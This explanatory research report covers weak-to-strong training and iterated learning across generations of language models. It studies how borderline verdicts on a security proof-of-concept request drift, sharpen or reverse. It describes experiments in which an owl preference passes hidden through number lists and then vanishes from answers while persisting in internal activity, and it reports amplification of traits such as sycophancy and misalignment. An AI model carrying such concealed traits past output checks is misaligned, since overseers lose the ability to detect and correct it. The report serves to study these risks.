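Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that disagreeing with the teacher can guarantee an improvement. Let $t$, $s$ and $y$ be the teacher's, the student's and the correct answers, expressed as numbers, and let $d$ be the average squared difference between two sets of answers. Then

$$d(s,y)\le d(t,y)-d(s,t).$$

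The student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount of their disagreement. This holds under three assumptions:

- The student finds the closest match to the teacher's labels among the functions it can learn.
- Those functions form a convex set, meaning that the student can also learn any weighted average of two of them. This is true if it trains only a final linear layer.
- The correct function is in the set.

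The proof is geometric. The student is the point in the set closest to the teacher, and the correct answer is also in the set, so the lines from the student to the teacher and to the correct answer meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the correct answer is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

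In experiments with artificial data and with predictions of molecules' properties, the student's gain over its teacher closely matched its disagreement with the teacher. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally minimise. The extended result has an additional error term if the student's functions don't form a convex set.

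Suppose two users ask for the same proof of concept. One says that she maintains the server, and the other gives no reason. The teacher helps the maintainer 80% of the time and the other user 50%. The student can't take the stated reason into account, so it has to treat both users alike, and it matches the teacher most closely by helping each 65% of the time. The disagreement is $0.15^2=0.0225$. The table shows how much better or worse this disagreement makes the student under three assumptions about how often a model ought to help. All the figures are invented.

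| Correct rate for maintainer / other user | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0.0250 | 0.0025 | +0.0225 |
| 70% / 60% | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | +0.0075 |
| 80% / 50% | 0 | 0.0225 | −0.0225 |

If the stated reason should make no difference, perhaps because anyone can claim to maintain a server, the theorem applies and all of the student's disagreement with the teacher is a gain. If the reason should affect the answer exactly as much as it affected the teacher's, the student can't learn the correct function, and the same disagreement is a loss.

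Charikar and colleagues observed such a reversal when they swapped the two models' roles, and the disagreement then matched the student's loss of accuracy. In another test, they pretrained both networks on very little data, and the larger one learned a worse representation than the smaller one. They conclude that "weak" and "strong" should describe the quality of a model's representation, not only its ability to express complicated functions. A student may therefore be better than its teacher at analysing software flaws but worse at recognising where the developer wants to draw the line.

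### Telling correction from drift

For an edge case, people disagree about which row of the table is right. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that the models' outputs can't settle such a question. They describe two situations with identical teachers, students and unlabelled data, but different correct answers. Training on one teacher's labels reduces the squared error by 3 in the first situation and increases it by 1 in the second. Any method that uses only the outputs to predict the direction of this change will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations.

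Their analysis also identifies the missing information. With bars for averages over all requests, the student's gain is

$$\overline{t^2}-\overline{s^2}-2\,\overline{y\,(t-s)}.$$

A developer can measure $t$ and $s$ directly. The correct answer $y$ appears only in a product with $t-s$, so it affects the result only on requests where teacher and student differ. A developer who can afford a few hundred expert rulings should get them for those requests.

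The people who wrote the rule are the most authoritative source of $y$. If three of five rule-writers would allow the proof of concept, the developer could set $y$ to 0.6 and measure both models against that. But another panel might split differently, as Saebo and colleagues' security experts often did. If the gain is positive under one panel's rulings and negative under another's, the change is a correction only if one accepts the first panel's rulings.

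Having the teacher reason for longer would take fewer resources. If its verdict then matches the student's, the student has probably corrected an answer the teacher gave with too little reasoning. If the teacher's verdict stays the same, the student has departed from a verdict that holds up under longer reasoning, although a weak teacher may still be wrong. Reasoning can also shift verdicts in either direction for no clear reason, as it did in Tang and Yen's tests.

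The teacher's stated reasons allow a more specific check of whether the student is applying the same standard. Suppose the teacher says it declined the PHP request because the proof of concept would let an intruder take over the server. The code actually only makes PHP crash, so a student that helps has applied the teacher's standard more accurately than the teacher did. If the teacher instead says that a crash is harmful enough to justify declining, a student that helps has adopted a different standard. A stated reason may not be the real cause of a verdict, so the developer should also change the fact cited in the reason and see whether the teacher's verdict changes.

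Burns and colleagues didn't need such checks because their tasks came with correct answers. For edge cases the checks are only proposals, and they could conflict. The people who wrote the rule might agree with the student while the teacher, after reconsidering, still refuses. The student would then have applied the rule better but become less faithful to its teacher.

### How trusting the student replaces the teacher's verdict

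The confidence term would change many borderline verdicts without any such check. With it, the student trains towards the target

$$(1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha\,\hat s,$$

where $t$ is the teacher's probability of a verdict and $\hat s$ is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if its probability is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0 to its full value over the first fifth of training. The full value was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

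Suppose the teacher helps with the proof of concept 60% of the time, $\alpha$ is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.5. If pretraining has left the student inclined to help 70% of the time, its target is $0.25\times0.60+0.75=0.90$, so it is trained to help more often than the teacher does. If pretraining has left it inclined to help 30% of the time, its target is $0.25\times0.60=0.15$, so it is trained to usually decline, even though the teacher usually helps.

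When $\alpha$ is 0.75, the student's leaning determines whether the target is above or below 0.5, however certain the teacher is. The teacher can change this outcome only by changing the student's leaning early in training, and it has less time to do so in edge cases. For a student inclined to refuse, the target stays above 0.5 for the first 13% of training if the teacher helps 98% of the time, but only for the first 4% if the teacher helps 60% of the time.

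The threshold can also change a verdict. Burns and colleagues adjusted it so that exactly half of the examples in each training batch counted as a yes, which suited their balanced datasets. If a student leans towards helping with most of the requests in a batch, a request it would help with 55% of the time could fall below the threshold, and training would push the student towards refusing it. The result would depend on which other requests were in the batch.

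When a question has a correct answer, a strong student's pretraining is often a better guide than a weak teacher, which is why the method can work well. But in an edge case, the student's preference may reflect what was common in its pretraining text, not the developer's rule.

Other methods also favour the student's own view. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the strong model decide whether it needs the weak labels. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) train the student a second time on only the examples where it is confident, which would probably leave out most edge cases. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* proposes keeping the student's internal representations close to those it learned in pretraining.

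A developer who wants the student to keep a particular ruling could exempt those examples from the confidence term, or add the ruling to the training data as a correct label. Training on weak labels may also make such rulings easier to learn. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct answers to fit a simple classifier to the strong model's internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers gave 82%.

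## What happens over several generations of models

A student model can go on to teach the next model. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call the resulting chain a lineage in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They point out that developers may create one by accident, because the web text they collect for training increasingly comes from earlier models. A borderline judgment can change in each generation, so a shift too small to notice in one student could become large after several.

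### Three paths from the same starting point

Suppose the first model in a lineage writes the proof of concept 60% of the time, and each later model trains only on the previous model's answers. The table shows how often later models would write it under three processes. These figures are original calculations, not results from a study.

| Process | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Eventually |
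|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening: sampling at temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Drift: ten answers per generation (average over many lineages) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 in 60% of lineages, 0 in 40% |
| Pull: ten answers, and students that start out inclined to refuse (average) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Sharpening alone strengthens the more likely verdict over generations but never reverses it. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the odds of helping in each generation, so odds of 1.5 become 2.25, then 5.1, then 25.6. Keeping the majority of five answers in each generation has much the same effect, raising the probability of helping from 0.6 to 0.68, 0.81 and then 0.95. A temperature of 0.9 has little effect on a single student, but it would raise that probability to 0.96 after about 20 generations.

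Drift needs no bias at all. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022), who study how languages change, use the word for any unbiased sampling error, and note that it is stronger in smaller samples. Suppose the developer records $n$ answers at temperature 1 and the next model copies the recorded share exactly. Ten answers from a model at 0.60 will often include five or seven helpful ones instead of six, and the next model then starts from 0.50 or 0.70. The recorded share has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$, so after one generation

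$$\mathbb{E}[p'(1-p')]=\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)p(1-p).$$

The quantity $p(1-p)$ is largest at an even split and zero when the model always gives the same verdict. Its expected value halves about every seven generations with ten answers per generation, and about every 700 with a thousand. Once $p$ reaches 0 or 1 in a lineage, it stays there. Because drift leaves the average $p$ over many lineages at 0.60, 40% of them must end up always refusing, even though refusal was the first model's minority verdict. The overall refusal rate across many unrelated requests would still be about 40%, so it would not reveal the change.

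The pull in the last row comes from the students' own initial leanings, which a limited number of examples only partly overrides. In this example, the average falls below 0.5 after one generation. Because of chance, though, only about 62% of first students would refuse more often than they help.

### Why the student's own leaning wins

The calculation for the pull comes from research on human language. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from someone who learned it the same way. Each learner in the model uses Bayes' rule to combine a prior $P(h)$, the probability of each possible language $h$ before any evidence, with the observed data $d$ to get a posterior $P(h\mid d)$. The learner then draws a language at random from the posterior and uses it to produce data for the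 next learner.

Suppose that, over many such chains, the current speakers' languages already occur with their prior probabilities. The probability that the next learner picks language $h$ is then

$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h)=P(h),$$

so the prior reproduces itself. Griffiths and Kalish show that the chain also reaches this state from any starting language, as long as learners can move between all the languages. The first speaker's language is only one piece of evidence, whereas the prior has a fresh effect on every learner.

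For a borderline request, the "language" is a rate of helping. The table uses a Beta(1,4) prior, which works as if the student had already seen one helpful answer and four refusals, for an average of 0.2. If $k$ of the teacher's $n$ answers are helpful, the average of the posterior is

$$\frac{1+k}{5+n}.$$

With six helpful answers out of ten, this is 7/15, or 0.47. Each generation multiplies the expected distance from 0.2 by $n/(n+5)$, which is two thirds here. More data slows the movement toward 0.2 but doesn't stop it. With 100 answers per generation, the average would fall below 0.5 after six generations, and with 1,000 it would take 58.

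Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, applied iterated learning to frequencies, the closest match to a model's rate of helping. *Words as alleles* connects Bayesian learners to biologists' models of genetic drift. Random drift can therefore scatter the verdicts in a lineage of models while the prior determines where they cluster.

*Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) proves that a slight, steady increase in the length of training lets a language survive. In the example above, doubling the number of answers each generation would leave the average at about 0.37 instead of 0.20. The first verdict would still reverse, but the lineage would keep some trace of it.

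The result changes if each learner chooses the most likely hypothesis instead of sampling one. With the same Beta(1,4) prior, the most likely rate after seeing $k$ helpful answers out of $n$ is $k/(n+3)$. The average rate then falls from 0.60 to 0.46, 0.36 and 0.27 over three generations, and continues toward zero. Students inclined to refuse 80% of the time therefore eventually produce models that always refuse.

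A two-language example in Griffiths and Kalish's paper can be applied to a lenient policy and a strict one that agree on half of all requests. Each learner sees one verdict on one request, 5% of verdicts are slips, and every learner gives the lenient policy a prior probability of 60%. If learners sample, a model late in the lineage has a 60% chance of being lenient. If they choose the likeliest policy, the paper's formula puts that chance at 95%. The result is the same for any prior between 50% and 95%, so even a slight shared leaning toward leniency makes nearly all late models lenient.

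It isn't clear which kind of learner a language model resembles. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent can be seen as finding the most likely hypothesis, but a trained model still samples its answers. Their analysis also assumes that all learners have the same prior. That fits a developer who fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model each time, but a newly pretrained base would have a different prior, and the lineage would then move toward different judgments.

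### Evidence from people and language models

An experiment in *Iterated Learning* (2007) confirmed the main prediction with people. Participants learned relationships between quantities from one another's answers, and the relationships they ended up with reflected their own biases.

Something similar seems to happen with language models. According to *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), work from 2024 showed that iterated learning gradually amplifies subtle biases in a model's prior. Ren and colleagues proved a result of this kind that year and tested it on a bias about answer length by repeatedly applying DPO, the preference training described earlier. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats repeated fine-tuning as iterated learning. Each generation receives 50,000 passages from the one before, far more than in typical experiments with people, and the paper reports that this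 slows the amplification of biases but doesn't stop it. In the formula $n/(n+5)$, increasing $n$ also slows the amplification without stopping it.

The pull can appear even without training. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), each model received a text, produced a new one and passed it on. Biases too small to notice in a single text could accumulate until the texts approached an "attractor", the state the chain tends towards. Attractors were stronger for toxicity than for length. If a developer has models rewrite training data several times, the borderline verdicts in that data might therefore shift before any student model trains on it.

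### Ten generations of owl-loving models

Vo and colleagues directly tested the hidden transfer of traits through number lists across a lineage of models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 short answers that all mentioned owls, including answers to questions such as "What's on your mind?" This teacher then continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only the responses made of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, had it generate its own, and repeated the process for ten generations. They ran three lineages, each starting from a different teacher.

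At every generation, each model answered 20 questions that called for choosing an animal, and it answered each question three times. A keyword search counted the answers that mentioned owls. A human checker agreed with the search on all 340 answers in a sample.

Vo and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Training had moved each teacher's activity away from the original model's in a particular direction. For each lineage, they took the direction from the other two lineages' teachers and measured how far every student had moved along it.

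| Model | Answers that mention owls | Internal movement, as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Teachers | 100% | 100% |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% | 71–80% |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% | 56–58% |

Both measures dropped most at the first step, the only one where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, the owl rate kept falling while the internal measure levelled off. A curve fitted to the internal measure in generations one to seven predicted the next three almost exactly. If the curve continued to hold, the hundredth generation would still have moved 45% as far as the teacher.

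The decline fits the pull towards the student's prior. Every student began as a copy of a model that never mentioned owls, and the owl rate fell towards zero in all three lineages. Drift alone would tend to separate the lineages, but they stayed close together as their rates fell from 53–58% to 18–25%. Temperature can't have contributed by sharpening the outputs, because the models wrote their numbers at temperature 1.

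The simple formula doesn't fully describe the result, though. It predicts that the same fraction of the distance survives each generation, but the fraction of the owl rate that survived rose from an average of 86% per generation in the first half of the lineage to 93% in the second. Vo and colleagues can't tell whether the rate would eventually reach zero or settle at some higher level.

The effect on an edge case depends on how the original model, which supplies the fresh copies, handles it. If the original model helps with the proof of concept 20% of the time and a developer has trained the first teacher to help 60% of the time, the pull toward the original model would gradually undo that training. If the original model already helped 60% of the time, the pull would keep the judgment where it is.

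### A preference that disappears from the answers

Vo and colleagues' main tests used Qwen's standard system prompt, which the students had also trained with. When the system prompt was empty, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of their 180 answers. When it introduced the model as ChatGPT, they mentioned owls in three. The teachers still mentioned owls in at least 75% of answers with an empty prompt, so the questions could bring out the preference. Nief and colleagues had found a similar dependence on the system prompt after a single step.

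The internal measure stayed positive on all 20 questions with an empty prompt, at 26 to 29% of the teachers' level. To test whether this was still related to owls, the team took the difference between a tenth-generation student and the original model and added it to the original model's internal activity. The original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers with an empty prompt, even though the students the difference came from never did.

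This is good evidence that the students had kept something capable of producing the preference. However, the push was very strong, about 93% of the normal size of the activity at that layer. The internal measure is also ambiguous by itself, because under the standard prompt it was positive in a fourth lineage that had failed to pass on the preference. Adding that lineage's difference to the original model produced no owls.

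### How far the owl result reaches

Vo and colleagues planned one of the three lineages in advance and chose the other two because their teachers wrote plenty of usable numbers. That choice matters because the share of number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across eight teachers, even though their training differed only in the random seed and all eight mentioned owls in every answer. The teacher of the failed lineage mostly answered in words, which left only 444 examples for its first student.

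The small amount of data explains much of that failure. When the team trained students on 444 random examples from a successful lineage, only 3.9% of their answers mentioned owls, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on the full set. (The team used an older set of questions here, so these figures aren't comparable with the table.) Transfer is weaker with fewer examples, as the pull predicts. The published decay rates therefore describe three favourable lineages, not the average one.

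The experiment tested one strong, harmless preference in one model, using low-rank fine-tuning and a fresh copy of the same base model in each generation. It shows that a trait can last for ten generations under those conditions. It did not measure a teacher's 60 to 40 judgment, which is much weaker than a preference that appears in every answer.

The results suggest that a lineage may lose a judgment on some requests and keep it on others. At generation one, 15 to 18 of the 20 questions, depending on the lineage, had at least one answer that mentioned owls. By generation ten, 6 to 9 did. Where the preference survived, it weakened more slowly than it would have if every question had lost the same share. The team treats this as only a rough indication because there were three answers per question.

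### Seven traits and the effect of starting afresh

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied traits that appear openly in the training text. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) The seven traits were mystical bliss, misalignment, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, contempt for humanity and pessimism about Nvidia's share price. The team trained a model on a small set of examples of one trait, then trained each new generation on the previous one's responses. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The team counted a trait as amplified if its score at the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

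When supervised fine-tuning (SFT) started from a fresh copy of the model each generation, traits usually held steady or faded. The bliss trait stayed roughly constant when each generation passed on 250 or 1,000 responses, and with enough data it lasted for at least 20 generations. In a separate experiment where models wrote documents instead of chat responses, traits grew stronger in 12 of 270 runs.

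The exceptions look like drift. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples and each generation passed on 30 or 40 responses, but when the first model trained on 26 examples, the trait fell to almost nothing by the sixth generation. Roe and colleagues repeated several of the amplified runs ten times from the same first model, changing only the random seed. The increase in superstitious optimism never recurred, and the increase in sycophancy recurred in five of ten runs. When they also retrained the first model, the increase never recurred. An effect that depends on the random seed and on a few dozen examples is probably sampling error that happened to increase the trait.

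These results are consistent with Ren and colleagues' proof that biases in a model's prior grow, because Roe and colleagues added their traits by fine-tuning, so the traits were not part of the fresh copies' prior. Iterated learning predicts that a leaning already in the base model will strengthen and that one added later will fade. Roe and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-2's political bias grew when it trained repeatedly on its own political documents.

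Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used DPO with the latest model's responses as preferred and the initial model's as rejected, as if users always liked the newest version best. Traits reliably grew, in some runs to an extreme, when each generation continued from the previous one's weights, but mostly didn't grow when each generation restarted from the initial model.

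A simplified calculation shows why restarting from the initial weights matters. Let $D$ be the difference in log odds between the latest model and the initial one, and suppose one round of training shifts a model's log odds by $cD$ in the same direction. If each round continues from the latest weights, the new difference is $(1+c)D$, so it grows every round. If each round restarts from the initial weights, the new difference is $cD$, which shrinks every round if $c$ is below 1. If the initial model helped with the proof of concept 50% of the time, the first trained model helped 60% of the time, and $c$ is 0.5, the two lineages would develop as follows.

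| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues from the latest weights | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Restarts from the initial model | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Like sharpening, continued DPO builds each round on the last, but it exaggerates the distance from the initial model rather than from an even split. That can reverse a verdict. If the initial model helped 80% of the time and the first trained model 60%, the next round would lower the rate to 48%, below half.

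The calculation also fits the one setup in which restarting did produce amplification. That setup used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, which would make $c$ larger. The calculation doesn't explain why the growth there stopped after the second round.

Amplification after SFT usually made the text worse, and one superstitious model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis, which a developer would notice. With continued DPO, the text mostly stayed coherent, although sentences became much shorter. The variety of responses rose at first, so a check for repetitive output could miss the amplification. Roe and colleagues tested each trait with 12 questions and scored overall style, so a borderline verdict could have reversed in any of these runs without their detecting it.

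### Model collapse and the case for keeping old data

Research on model lineages began with a broader problem than edge-case judgments. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., *Nature*, 2024) showed that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose diversity, a failure known as model collapse. Much of this loss is random drift, in which an answer too rare to appear in one generation's sample is missing from the next generation's training data.

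Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that collapse comes from replacing old data, and that developers can prevent it by keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it. Later theory supports them. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) reviews work on which mixtures of real and synthetic data keep repeated training stable.

But a stable lineage doesn't necessarily preserve its borderline judgments. The table shows how the same remedy affects the three processes when a judgment starts at 0.60. In one column, each model trains only on the latest ten answers, and in the other, it trains on all the answers so far, including the first model's. The sharpening row assumes enough answers that chance can be ignored. These are again original calculations.

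| After ten generations | Latest answers only | All answers so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening at temperature 0.5: rate of helping | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Drift: expected $p(1-p)$, which starts at 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Pull towards 0.20: average rate of helping | 0.21 | 0.47 |

Keeping old answers works best against drift. The expected value of $p(1-p)$ never falls below 84% of its starting value, however long the lineage runs, so the models usually stay uncertain. But a typical lineage still ends up about 19 percentage points away from 0.60, far enough to reverse the verdict in many cases.

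The pull causes harm only in the first generation, because each model adds answers at the rate the pool already implies. Sharpening continues, but more slowly. Fresh human labels in every round would limit it further, as Taori and Hashimoto's bound implies, but people would first have to agree how to label the borderline cases.

### When someone selects the answers

Developers and users also choose which outputs become training data. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a loop in which a model's owner selects outputs for training, the public then selects from what the new model produces, and the results go into the next dataset. Both the owner and the public are more likely to choose outputs they rate higher. The theory assumes that preferences never change and that each model reproduces the selected data perfectly.

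A small version of the selection step shows what this does to a borderline verdict. Suppose a selector sees two of the model's answers, keeps one, and prefers the helpful answer to the refusal with probability $w$. The next rate of helping is

$$p'=p^2+2p(1-p)w.$$

If $w$ is 0.6, a rate of 0.60 rises to 0.65, 0.69 and 0.74 over three generations. If $w$ is 0.4, it falls to 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, so the verdict has reversed by the third generation. The result resembles sharpening when the selector agrees with the teacher and the pull of a prior when it doesn't. But a prior pulls the rate only as far as the prior's average, whereas a selector with a constant preference, however slight, moves the rate toward 0 or 1.

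Falahati and colleagues prove that with two selectors, the owner and the public, the result depends on which outputs each rates highest. If they share some or all of these favourites, only the shared ones survive. If they share none, only the owner's favourites can survive, and the public just influences which of them do.

If the owner and the public agree only partly on which responses are best, later models could settle on a response that the first model rarely gave. Suppose the owner is equally happy with a refusal or a written explanation of the flaw, while the public is equally happy with the explanation or a working proof of concept. Only the explanation would remain in later models' outputs, even if the first model had almost always chosen one of the other two.

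Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the selectors' favourites differ, no process of this kind can do all of the following:

- keep outputs that only one selector favours, for both selectors
- give the two selectors equal influence
- reach the same result from any starting model.

An experiment with GPT-2 tested the theory, using the number of words in a response as the preference. When the owner and the public both wanted four-word responses, the average length settled at four within ten rounds and hardly varied. When the owner wanted shorter responses than the public, the average first moved into the owner's range, then rose to about four words as the public's choices took effect. The results support the theory's account of the dynamics, but they don't show how fast a contested verdict would change, because length is easy to measure and has no borderline cases.

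A later paper from the same group, *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), looks for a way to preserve disagreement. It proves that selection by several different reward functions can, under certain conditions, lead to a stable mixture of competing outputs. The mixture satisfies a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing something between parties with unequal weights. The paper therefore questions the view that a curated loop must collapse unless developers add real data.

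If there are two verdicts, and one group of selectors values only help while another values only refusal, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, this formula implies that the lineage settles at 60% help. The result would be the same whether the first model had helped 60% of the time or 10%, so the final split would depend on the balance between the selectors and not on the original judgment.
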